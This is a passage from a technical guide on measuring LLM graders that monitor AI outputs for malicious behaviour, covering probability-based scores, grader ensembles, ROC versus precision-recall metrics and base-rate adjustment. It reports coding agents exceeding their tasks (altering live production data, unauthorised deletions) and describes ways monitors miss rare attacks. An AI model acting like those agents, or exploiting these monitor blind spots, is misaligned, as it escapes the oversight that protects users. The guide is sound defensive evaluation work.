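| Mean of $k$ graders scoring from 1 to 10 | $k$ | Text from several models | Up to $9k + 1$ | Errors that the graders share |

### The probability of the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A yes/no verdict throws nearly all of this away. If the question is "Is this output malicious?", a finer score is

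$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose that one output has P(yes) = 0.02 and P(no) = 0.96, and another has P(yes) = 0.40 and P(no) = 0.58. The most likely answer is "no" for both, but their scores are 0.02 and 0.41.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured how much it helps to use the probabilities behind a grader's verdicts. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved maths problems and then judged whether their own answers were right. The judgements were evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. For Qwen2.5 7B on school-level problems, the plain verdicts had an AUROC of 0.582, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the probabilities behind them reached 0.873. The gain was at least 0.145 in all six combinations of model and test set. The study did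 not test malicious outputs, but most of the gain comes from breaking ties, and a malice grader's verdicts have just as many ties.

The probabilities do cluster at the ends of the scale, with between 68% and 96% of the scores in that experiment within 0.02 of either 0 or 1. Many were also tied, and Qwen2.5 7B's 1,319 scores on the school-level problems took only 137 different values. But at the cut-off for the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, no more than two answers shared a score in any of the six combinations. A team that stores the scores without rounding them can therefore still set a precise threshold there. Rounding can remove useful thresholds. When Sun and colleagues had only 200 evenly spaced thresholds available, they could accept at most 5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers while keeping errors below 5%. After they divided the log-odds by a constant to spread the scores out, they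 could accept between 63% and 75%. Storing the exact scores would have made the same thresholds available without rescaling.

Implementing the formula takes some care because "yes" can appear as "Yes", "YES" or "yes" with a space in front. A careless rule that counts every token starting with "no" matches 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including "November". Gulati and Wunder found that this hardly mattered because such tokens had almost no probability at that position. Using only the 20 most likely tokens, which is all that a commercial service typically returns, also made no practical difference.

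Access to token probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Only two of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested provided them. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI among the providers that withhold them, but one of those two models was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A team should check whether the specific model it plans to use provides token probabilities, and whether the provider's newer models still do.

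### The mean over score tokens

The same idea works for a numerical scale. Instead of taking the number that the grader writes, the team multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. Here are two outputs for which the most likely score is 7:

| Probability of score | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
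| Output B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

For output A, the weighted sum is 5 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.08 = 7.12. The scores have a total probability of 0.98, because 0.02 went to tokens that aren't scores, so the mean is 7.12 / 0.98 = 7.27. For output B, the mean is 5.20 / 0.98 = 5.31. The two outputs have the same stated score, but A's mean is 1.96 higher.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the mode (the single most likely judgment). They had four models, all now old, judge pairs of answers, and measured how often each method favoured the answer labelled better in human-checked data. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

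Most of the difference between the mean and the mode comes from ties. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9, the mode was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. In those tied pairs, the mean was higher for the better answer 72% of the time. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs were tied. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20%.

Wang and colleagues also tried lowering an answer's mean score when the grader gave some probability to much worse scores, and this helped slightly. The equivalent for a malice grader would be to raise an output's score when the grader gives even a small probability to a 9 or 10. That seems worth trying when a miss would do serious harm, although their experiments covered only answer quality.

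A score from 0 to 100 may take two tokens, one for each digit. To get the finer score they used to reach 98% accuracy, Merdjanovska and colleagues multiplied the average tens digit by ten and added the average units digit. Across four datasets, this raised the number of distinct values from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227, and it cost no more than asking for the number. The ranking barely changed (AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670), so nearly all of the benefit was finer resolution.

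The method is approximate because the model gives probabilities for the units digit only for the tens digit it wrote. If a model assigns equal probability to 85 and 90 and happens to write 90, the calculation gives 85, but the true mean is 87.5. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this, and so does a scale from 1 to 10, but only if "10" is a single token.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) combines the weighted mean with a 100-point scale to stop graders from scoring one answer higher and then preferring the other in a direct comparison. With Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, such conflicts fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Part of that drop is automatic, because the paper also counts a conflict when two answers have equal scores but one wins the comparison, and scores on a fine scale are rarely equal. Anyone copying the method should divide by the total probability, as in the example above. The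 formula printed in the paper applies an exponential to the probabilities first, which, taken literally, would pull every score on a 100-point scale towards the middle.

### When the grader explains itself first

Token probabilities are most informative when the grader writes its verdict first. If it has just written a page of reasoning that ends "so the agent disabled the test on purpose", the next token is almost certain to be "yes", however close the case was. Another run might reason its way to "no" with the same certainty, so the token probability from a single run doesn't show how much the verdict depends on which reasoning the grader happened to write.

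Wang and colleagues found that, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.103 when it scored immediately and 0.039 when it explained itself first. Skipping the explanation gave better results in 30 of their 40 comparisons that used the mean. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, reasoning cut the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's token probabilities from 0.623 to 0.529, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

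Reasoning can still improve the score that a grader states. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models graded records of coding agents' work, once with built-in reasoning set high and once with it off or at its lowest setting. Reasoning clearly improved the small models' scores but made little difference for the strongest models. All the models had to write a structured explanation in both cases, which may be why the strongest gained so little.

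One compromise is to ask the grader for the score first and the explanation second. The probabilities then stay informative and the reviewer still gets an explanation, though the grader will write it to justify whichever score it gave. If the grader needs to reason before it can judge well, running it several times is better.

### Repeated runs

A team can run the same grader several times, with randomness switched on, and use the share of runs that end in "malicious" as the score. This works with any model that returns text, and it captures the variation between different lines of reasoning. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, four runs of Qwen3-32B with reasoning on gave an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.529 for the token probabilities. With reasoning off, the token probabilities did better, at 0.623 compared with 0.573 for the four runs.

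Scoring an output by the share of runs that return a "malicious" verdict gives poor resolution for the number of runs required. Four runs give five possible scores: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If a subtle attack draws a "malicious" verdict in 5% of runs, four runs will miss it 81% of the time, and even twenty runs will miss it 36% of the time.

Averaging the numbers a grader states over the runs gives finer-grained scores than counting its verdicts. With reasoning off, averaging performed about as well as the digit method, but it cost 6.8 times as much as a bare label, while the digit method cost 1.7 times as much.

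Scoring every output in the stream ten times would take a million calls. We could instead repeat only the outputs that score 5 or more on the first run, about 4,071 of them. Scoring each of these nine more times would add about 36,600 calls. The 25 malicious outputs that scored below 5 would still be missed.

Another option is to vary the question. Sun and colleagues asked each model ten narrower questions about every item and combined the answers with a logistic regression. The median number of levels rose from 6 to 228. But the ranking improved in only 4 of the 25 combinations, or 9 of 25 when they used ten paraphrases of the original question, and it often got worse for strong models. Their way of measuring ranking may have exaggerated the decline, but it was sometimes large. Averaging the ten answers failed badly on one dataset, because "yes" indicated the positive class for some questions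 and the negative class for others. The regression fixed that, but it needs labelled examples, and a team with few malicious outputs may not want to use them for this.

### Averaging different graders

Apollo Research tested its 16 models as graders on 2,904 real coding-agent sessions, each with an injected failure such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. Each grader read the whole session and scored its severity from 1 to 10, following written criteria. Severity differs slightly from suspicion. A clear rule violation can still score 2 because the damage was trivial, so a threshold on severity excludes minor violations along with benign outputs.

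The graders differed systematically in harshness, so a threshold chosen for one model can't simply be reused for another. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production process that altered live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7. In another session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, but Opus 4.8 gave it a 3 and GPT-5.5 a 7. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would correctly flag the first session and raise a false alarm on the second, while Opus 4.8 would flag neither.

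If a grader always scored two points too low, its ranking would be unaffected and the team could lower the threshold by two. But some models score mild cases too high and severe ones too low, and the same model can be lenient in one setting and harsh in another. Apollo Research found that Claude models often spotted a violation and then discounted it because the work looked local or internal.

Averaging scores from different models worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model. Repeating a run cancels random variation but not a model's consistent leniency or harshness, and the strongest models varied little between runs. The best single model, Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, where 1 means identical order. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Those gains are small and probably overstated, because Apollo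 Research picked the best combinations on the same data it used to score them. The finer scale is a more dependable benefit, since two ten-point scores have 19 possible averages and three have 28.

The graders in an average should come from different companies. If two graders' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

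If two graders' errors are independent, averaging their scores halves the error variance. Within the Claude family, the correlation between errors reached 0.78, and at that level averaging removes only 11% of the variance. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the correlation between errors was 0.76. All the best combinations used models from different families.

An average can also hide a correct alarm from a single grader. If one grader spots an attack and scores it 10 while the other two score it 1, the mean is 4. Taking the highest score would keep the correct alarm, but also every false alarm that any of the three raises.

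The reference scores also came from models. Apollo Research built a longer process in which several models, told which failure had been inserted, scored and corrected each case. It refined the process until the results matched staff judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. A mistake that most models share could still enter the reference scores and count as correct. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any model agreed with the reference, so agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. The correlations cover the whole severity scale, and only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10, too few to show how well a grader separates the worst cases from the rest.

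Cost may determine which model or combination to use. At the prices Apollo Research reported, grading 100,000 outputs the length of its sessions would cost about $4,000 with Gemini 3 Flash, $42,000 with Opus 4.8 and $89,000 with the three-model combination. Adding GPT-5.4 Nano to Gemini 3 Flash would raise the total to only about $4,400, and averaging the scores of two cheap models often works better than a single run of an expensive model.

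## Reading ROC and precision-recall curves

A grader that scores outputs from 1 to 10 has several operating points, and comparing two such graders requires seeing all of them. The two standard plots are the ROC curve, which shows recall against FPR, and the precision-recall curve, which shows precision against recall. Papers often reduce each curve to the area under it. When malicious outputs are rare, the grader with the larger area under one curve can have the smaller area under the other, and researchers disagree about which area to trust.

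### Drawing both curves

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for the invented grader starts at a threshold above 10, where the grader flags nothing and FPR and recall are both zero. Each time the threshold drops by one score, the curve gains a point. At threshold 10, the grader catches 10 of the 200 malicious test outputs and raises no false alarms, so the next point has an FPR of 0 and a recall of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 9 flags another 30 malicious outputs and 5 benign ones, which moves the point up by 0.15 and right by 0.0005. At threshold 1, the grader flags everything, so the curve ends in the top right corner.

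| Threshold | FPR | Recall | Youden's J | Precision on the test set | Precision in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
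| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

A grader that flagged outputs at random would flag the same share of both classes, so its points would lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Youden's J, which is recall minus FPR, is the height of a point above that diagonal. J is highest here at threshold 3, but that is a poor reason to choose that threshold when positives are rare.

The precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds as the ROC curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show that on a given test set each point on one curve matches exactly one point on the other, as long as recall is above zero. The precision-recall curve combines the same measurements of the grader with a base rate, so the last two columns of the table give two very different precision-recall curves for the same ROC curve. Random flagging produces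 a horizontal line at the base rate, which is about 0.02 on the test set and 0.001 in the stream.

#### Between the points

On a ROC plot, you can join neighbouring points with straight lines, because a team can reach any point on the line by choosing at random between the two thresholds. The reviewers in the previous section had time to read 500 flagged outputs, but no threshold flagged exactly 500. They could read every output that scores 8 or more and a random 260 of the 819 that score 7. On average, they would find about 46 malicious outputs.

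On a precision-recall plot, a straight line between two thresholds gives the wrong precision for the points between them. The precision of those 500 flags is 46/500, or about 0.09, but a straight line between thresholds 8 and 7 would put it at 0.13. The true curve lies below the line because only about 2% of the outputs that score 7 are malicious, so precision drops quickly when reviewers start adding them and then levels off.

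Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can greatly overstate the area under it. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which the only measured threshold has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines from that point give an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031. Their method adds true positives one at a time, adds false positives in proportion, and recalculates precision at each step. *Precrec*, which presents an R package, reports that software for drawing precision-recall curves often neglects important details of the calculation, so it is worth checking how a program joins the points.

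### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the invented grader's ROC curve, the AUROC from the previous section, is 0.935. A random malicious output therefore has a 93.5% chance of outscoring a random benign one, counting ties as half.

Take a malicious test output with a score of 7. It outscores 9,900 of the 10,000 benign outputs and ties with another 80, so its chance is (9,900 + 40) / 10,000 = 0.994. The AUROC is the average of these chances over all malicious outputs:

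$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_s m_s\left(B_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b_s\right)$$

Here $m_s$ is the share of malicious outputs with score $s$, $b_s$ is the share of benign outputs with that score, and $B_s$ is the share of benign outputs with a lower score. From score 10 down to score 1, the terms in brackets are 1, 0.99975, 0.99875, 0.994, 0.975, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.35.

Malicious outputs that score 7 or more rank above nearly every benign output, so raising their scores would barely increase the AUROC. The AUROC is 0.935, and about four fifths of the 0.065 gap between it and 1 comes from the 30 malicious outputs that score 1 or 2. At a base rate of 0.1%, no team is likely to set its threshold low enough to catch those outputs.

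Improvements that matter in deployment may therefore barely change the AUROC. If the grader raised half as many false alarms at threshold 7 and nothing else changed, its precision at that threshold in the stream would rise from 5.7% to 10.7%, but its AUROC would rise only from 0.935 to 0.936.

#### Yes/no graders

The ROC curve of a yes/no grader is two straight lines, from the bottom left corner to its single operating point and from there to the top right corner. The area below them is a triangle plus a trapezoid:

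$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{FPR}\cdot\text{TPR}}{2} + \frac{(1-\text{FPR})(1+\text{TPR})}{2} = \frac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict equals its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious outputs the grader flags and the share of benign outputs it does not flag. It also equals (1 + J)/2. The plain verdicts Gulati and Wunder tested had an AUROC of 0.582, so their J was only 0.16.

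If the invented grader gave only a yes/no answer, with "malicious" for scores of 7 or higher, its AUROC would drop from 0.935 to (1 + 0.60 − 0.01)/2 = 0.795, even though it would flag the same outputs at that threshold. An AUROC comparison between a yes/no grader and one that gives scores therefore partly measures the difference in answer format. Comparing the two at the same FPR is fairer.

### What a lower base rate changes

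The invented grader has an AUROC of 0.935 on both the test set and the stream, provided that the score distributions within each class stay the same. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing results from test sets with different shares of malicious examples. It also means that a grader can have a high AUROC and very low precision. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate.

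Average precision does change. It summarises the precision-recall curve by weighting the precision at each threshold by the recall that the threshold adds:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

$R_n$ and $P_n$ are the recall and precision at the $n$th threshold, counting from the highest. On the test set, the first 5% of malicious outputs are caught at a precision of 1.00, the next 15% at 0.89, the next 20% at 0.80, and so on, and the sum is 0.51. With the precisions from the stream, the sum is 0.14.

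The formula uses steps, so it leaves out operating points between thresholds. Davis and Goadrich's interpolation would raise the figure for the stream from 0.14 to 0.17, and connecting the points with straight lines would inflate it to 0.22. Papers call the results of all three methods AUPRC.

An average precision is hard to interpret without knowing what random scores would get. A value of 0.14 is well above that level, which is about 0.001 in the stream and 0.02 on the test set. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such measures, shows how average precision depends on the base rate, using simulated data at base rates of 50% and 1%. The two ROC curves coincided, while average precision was much lower at 1% but still far above the level for random scores. In a finite sample, that level is slightly higher than the base rate. It was 0.512 for the balanced set of 200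 items and 0.011 for the other set of 10,000.

#### Adjusting average precision to another base rate

Nobody has to collect a realistic mix of outputs to get the figure for the stream. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, recalculate precision for any reference base rate $\pi_0$ by giving each false positive a weight:

$$\text{precision at } \pi_0 = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + w\,\text{FP}}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}$$

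In the running example, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is 1/50 on the test set and the target odds are 1/999, so $w$ is 999/50, or about 20. Each false alarm on the test set therefore corresponds to about 20 in a stream with the same number of malicious outputs. At threshold 7, the adjusted precision is 120 / (120 + 1,998) = 0.057. The formula is Bayes' rule written in counts. Using the adjusted precisions in the sum above gives the adjusted average precision.

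Siblini and colleagues tested it on credit card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. They found that its results closely matched the average over 1,000 runs of a slower method, which randomly discards examples until the data reaches the chosen base rate. They call the adjusted figures "calibrated", which is unrelated to whether a grader's scores are correct probabilities.

The choice of $\pi_0$ can change how models rank. On four very imbalanced datasets, adjusting to a base rate of 50% produced rankings closer to those from AUROC than to those from unadjusted average precision. A team should use the base rate it expects in deployment. If it is unsure, it can use the lowest plausible rate, as Siblini and colleagues suggest, to see the worst case.

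Few published figures come with this adjustment. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for malicious skill files, which are downloadable instructions for coding agents. The detector searches each file for suspicious patterns and sends only the matching passages to an LLM grader. On a test set in which 9.1% of files are malicious, its AUPRC is 0.830. Two existing tools score 0.144 and 0.162, not far above the 0.091 expected from random scores. At its default setting, the detector has a recall of 0.769 and an FPR of 1.13%, which gives a precision of 87% on that set and would give 6% at a base rate of 0.1%. Readers can calculate precision at other base rates because the paper reports both recall and FPR, but they couldn't do so from the AUPRC alone.

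#### How much rests on a few benign outputs

Over a third of the invented grader's average precision of 0.14 comes from threshold 10, where it raised no false alarms on the test set. If its true FPR there is the upper bound of 0.0003, precision at that threshold is 0.14 instead of 1.00, and average precision falls to 0.10.

If we also use the upper limit for threshold 9, an FPR of 0.0012, the average precision falls to 0.08. Neither change moves the AUROC by more than 0.0002. AUROC is steadier because it depends so little on the top of the scale, which also makes it less useful here.

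### Looking where the grader can operate

On an ordinary ROC plot, the region that matters at a low base rate is too small to read. If the plot is 20 centimetres wide, threshold 7 is 2 millimetres from the left edge, and thresholds 8, 9 and 10 all fall within that gap.

A logarithmic FPR axis fixes this. If it runs from 0.0001 to 1, each tenfold increase takes up a quarter of the width, and threshold 7 moves to the middle. An FPR of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. One solution is to plot threshold 10 at the upper bound on its FPR, 0.0003, and mark the point as a bound.

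Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, discuss another way to magnify the left side, the concentrated ROC plot. It replaces the FPR, $x$, with

$$f(x) = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha x}}{1-e^{-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 7$, the half of the plot with an FPR below 0.5 expands to 97% of the width. That is still too little magnification when one output in a thousand is malicious, because FPRs below 1% get only 7% of the width, compared with half on the logarithmic axis.

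The simplest summary of this region is recall at a fixed FPR. For the invented grader, recall is 0.60 at an FPR of 1%. At a limit of 0.1% it is 0.20, because threshold 8 exceeds the limit and the team has to use threshold 9. A limit of 0.1% is too low for a test set with 500 benign examples, because 0.1% of 500 is only half a false alarm.

Partial AUROC averages recall over a range of FPRs instead of using a single point. The area under the invented grader's curve up to an FPR of 1% is 0.0045. Dividing by the width of 0.01 gives a mean recall of 0.45, compared with 0.005 for random flagging. The Python library scikit-learn rescales partial AUROC so that random flagging gets 0.5 and a perfect grader gets 1. On that scale, this grader scores 0.72.

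The FPR limit should depend on how many false alarms the team can handle. In the stream, an FPR of 1% means 999 false alarms and 0.1% means 100. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% reduces mean recall from 0.45 to 0.18. Someone who sets the limit after seeing the curves can often choose which grader scores best.

### Which area should decide between two graders?

ROC and precision-recall curves often rank two graders the same way. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one grader's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either, and the reverse also holds. At equal recall, both graders catch the same number of malicious outputs, so the one with the lower FPR raises fewer false alarms and has higher precision. With correct interpolation, the areas under the two kinds of curve can rank the graders differently only if the graders' curves cross.

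Suppose the invented grader has a rival whose curve crosses its own:

| FPR | Recall of the invented grader | Recall of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rival hardly ever gives a malicious output a score near the top, but it seldom gives one a very low score either. Which grader looks better depends on the summary:

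| Summary | Invented grader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.935 | 0.961 |
| Average precision, half of outputs malicious | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Average precision, test set (2% malicious) | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Average precision, stream (0.1% malicious) | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Mean recall below an FPR of 1% | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Davis and Goadrich constructed a similar pair of classifiers with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other had an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038.

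#### The argument for precision-recall plots

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people misread ROC plots when positives are rare. They simulated a classifier that caught 500 of 1,000 positives at a false positive rate of 0.16. That rate produces 160 false positives among 1,000 negatives and 1,600 among 10,000. The increase in negatives cuts precision from 76% to 24%, which lowers the classifier's point on the precision-recall plot but doesn't move it on the ROC plot.

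They also compared this classifier with another that ranked more of its positives at the very top. Both had an AUROC of 0.8, but the second had a higher area under the precision-recall curve and is the better choice for someone who can only check the highest-scoring cases.

The same thing happened with five real software tools for finding microRNA genes, tested on 111 genuine genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. A laboratory with money to test a few dozen candidates would probably do better with MiRFinder.

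This argument correctly favors the invented grader over the rival for a team whose reviewers can handle about 1,000 false alarms. At an FPR of 1% in the stream, the invented grader catches 60 malicious outputs and the rival catches 30, even though the rival has the higher AUROC. But the precision-recall plot helps only if it uses a realistic base rate. On a balanced test set, the rival would also have the higher average precision.

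#### The argument against preferring AUPRC

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They start by writing both areas as averages of the FPR. If you pick a malicious output at random and set the threshold $t$ at its score, then for scores without ties

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

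$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

The only difference between AUROC and AUPRC that depends on the grader is AUPRC's denominator, the share of all outputs that score above the threshold. In the stream, the invented grader flags 0.07% of outputs at threshold 9 and about 10% at threshold 3. Dividing by these shares multiplies the FPR by about 1,400 at threshold 9 and by 10 at threshold 3, while AUROC gives the FPR the same weight at both thresholds.

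AUROC and average precision weight improvements differently. Suppose a benign output ranks just above a malicious one, and a better grader swaps them. With 200 malicious and 10,000 benign outputs, the swap raises AUROC by 0.0000005 wherever the pair is in the ranking. It raises average precision by 0.0025 if the pair is at the top, but by about 4,000 times less if the pair is at ranks 1,000 and 1,001 and 119 other malicious outputs rank above the pair.

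McDermott and colleagues overstate their result when they claim as a theorem that a swap higher in the ranking always adds more to AUPRC. Moving the $k$th of $n$ malicious outputs from rank $r+1$ to rank $r$ adds $k/(n\,r(r+1))$ to average precision, so a lower swap can add more if enough malicious outputs lie between the two. For example, in a ranking of four benign outputs, six malicious, one benign and one malicious, moving the last malicious output up one rank adds slightly more than moving the first one up. Still, the tendency for higher swaps to add more is very strong when malicious outputs are rare and the list is long.

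On this account, the right measure depends on which mistakes matter most, and rarity alone doesn't determine that. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are the bigger concern, as in choosing which molecules to test in a laboratory. They recommend AUROC when misses are the bigger concern, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low.

The rival grader supports them. If flagged outputs go to a second, more expensive grader instead of to people, a first stage with an FPR of 10% would cut the second grader's workload by about 90%. At that FPR, the rival flags 95 of the 100 malicious outputs in the stream and the invented grader flags 85, and the rest never reach the second grader. The rival is therefore the better first stage. AUROC ranks it above the invented grader but average precision ranks it below, even though malicious outputs are as rare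 as before.

However, the advice to use AUROC when misses are serious holds only if serious misses lead to a low threshold. A team may consider every miss serious but have only enough reviewers for 1,000 false alarms. It then needs the grader with the best recall at an FPR of 1%, and choosing by AUROC would lead it to pick the rival.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC favours groups with more positives. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. Choosing changes by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the first group, and in one version it made the ranking within the second group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both. Evidence from four real datasets was mixed when the groups had similar base rates and clearer when the rates differed more. A grader that covers several kinds of traffic could have the same problem. For example, if malicious outputs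 are far more common in coding tasks than in ordinary chats, a team that tunes for average precision on the pooled data may neglect the chats. Reporting results separately for each kind of traffic would reveal this.

Part of the dispute comes from careless citation. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who never made it. Davis and Goadrich had argued that precision-recall *curves* can be more informative. A curve shows every operating point, while AUPRC averages over them, including ones a team would never use.

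McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity does not make AUPRC a better measure than AUROC. But when people review the flags, rarity usually forces a team to work at a very low FPR, where average precision at the deployment base rate tends to be a better basis than AUROC for choosing a grader. A team that knows how many false alarms it can handle doesn't need either metric, since it can compare the graders' recall at the corresponding FPR.

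### What to report

The counts of malicious and benign test outputs at each score are the most useful results to publish. For the invented grader, they are two columns of eight numbers, from which a reader can calculate everything in this section. With finer scores, a file listing each output's score and label provides the same information. If the test set has to stay private, a table of recall and FPR at a dozen thresholds, most with an FPR below 1%, is a good substitute.

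The main result should be recall at an FPR chosen before the test, with confidence intervals for both rates. For the invented grader at threshold 7, that would be a recall of 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) at an FPR of 0.010 (0.008 to 0.012). Any precision or average precision should be reported with its base rate and, if it is an area under the precision-recall curve, with the method used to join the points.

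AUROC is still worth including because it allows comparison with other papers and does not depend on the test set's mix of malicious and benign outputs. For a yes/no grader, recall and FPR are enough.

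## When a grader flags everything or nothing: testing for signal

A new grader run at a default threshold such as 0.5 may flag every output in the test set, or none. The cause may be a poorly chosen threshold or a bug in the code that reads the grader's replies. Before discarding the grader, a team should test whether its scores carry any signal, meaning that at some threshold they would predict the true labels better than chance.

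### Three graders that flag everything

Suppose three invented graders score the running example's 200 malicious and 10,000 benign outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and each flags every output that scores 0.5 or more:

- The compressed grader ranks the outputs exactly as the running example does, but squeezes the scores, so that 1 becomes 0.80, 7 becomes 0.92 and 10 becomes 0.99.
- The constant grader gives every output 0.90.
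- The random grader draws each score at random between 0.80 and 0.99.

| | Compressed | Constant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious outputs flagged | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Benign outputs flagged | 10,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision on the test set | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AUROC | 0.935 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |

It is impossible to distinguish these three graders by their flags alone. Precision equals the base rate for all of them, as it would with random flagging. Raising the compressed grader's threshold to 0.92 restores the earlier operating point, with a recall of 0.60 and an FPR of 1%, but no threshold helps the constant or the random grader.

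AUROC separates them because it depends only on the order of the scores, and squeezing the scores doesn't change their order. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises AUROC for ignoring whether the scores are sensible probabilities. That's a fair objection to using AUROC as a final measure, but the same property makes it a good test for signal when the threshold is in the wrong place.

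Graders that flag nothing should be tested for signal in the same way. If the three graders' scores ran from 0.01 to 0.20 instead, each would miss all 200 malicious outputs and raise no false alarms. J would again be 0, precision would be undefined (0 divided by 0), and accuracy would be 98%. The AUROCs would not change.

A real classifier can flag nothing at its default threshold and still carry signal. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, trained a classifier to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays. At the default threshold of 0.5, it never reported 11 of them in 12,000 test images. One of the 11 was an enlarged heart, present in 2.7% of the images. The classifier's AUROC for that finding was 0.830, and its average precision was 6.8 times the level expected from random scores.

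Nagarajan and Venkatapathy blame both the threshold and the calibration of the scores. The threshold alone might explain why the grader flags nothing, because even a perfectly calibrated score rarely reaches 0.5 when positives are rare. In the running example's stream, an output that scores 9 has a 23% chance of being malicious. If the grader reported that probability, a threshold of 0.5 would catch only the malicious outputs that score 10, which are 5 of the 100.

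Poor calibration can cause the same symptom. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, note that a detector may rank attacks correctly on average and still place many of them below the threshold. Reusing a threshold set for a harsher or more lenient model can also cause it. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation results, found that models given identical instructions used the same 1–10 scale differently.

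### Outputs without a verdict

The first step is to read the grader's raw replies, before calculating anything. A program has to extract a score or label from each reply, and it may assign a default label when the reply contains neither. If this happens with every reply, the grader appears to flag everything or nothing, even though none of the labels came from it.

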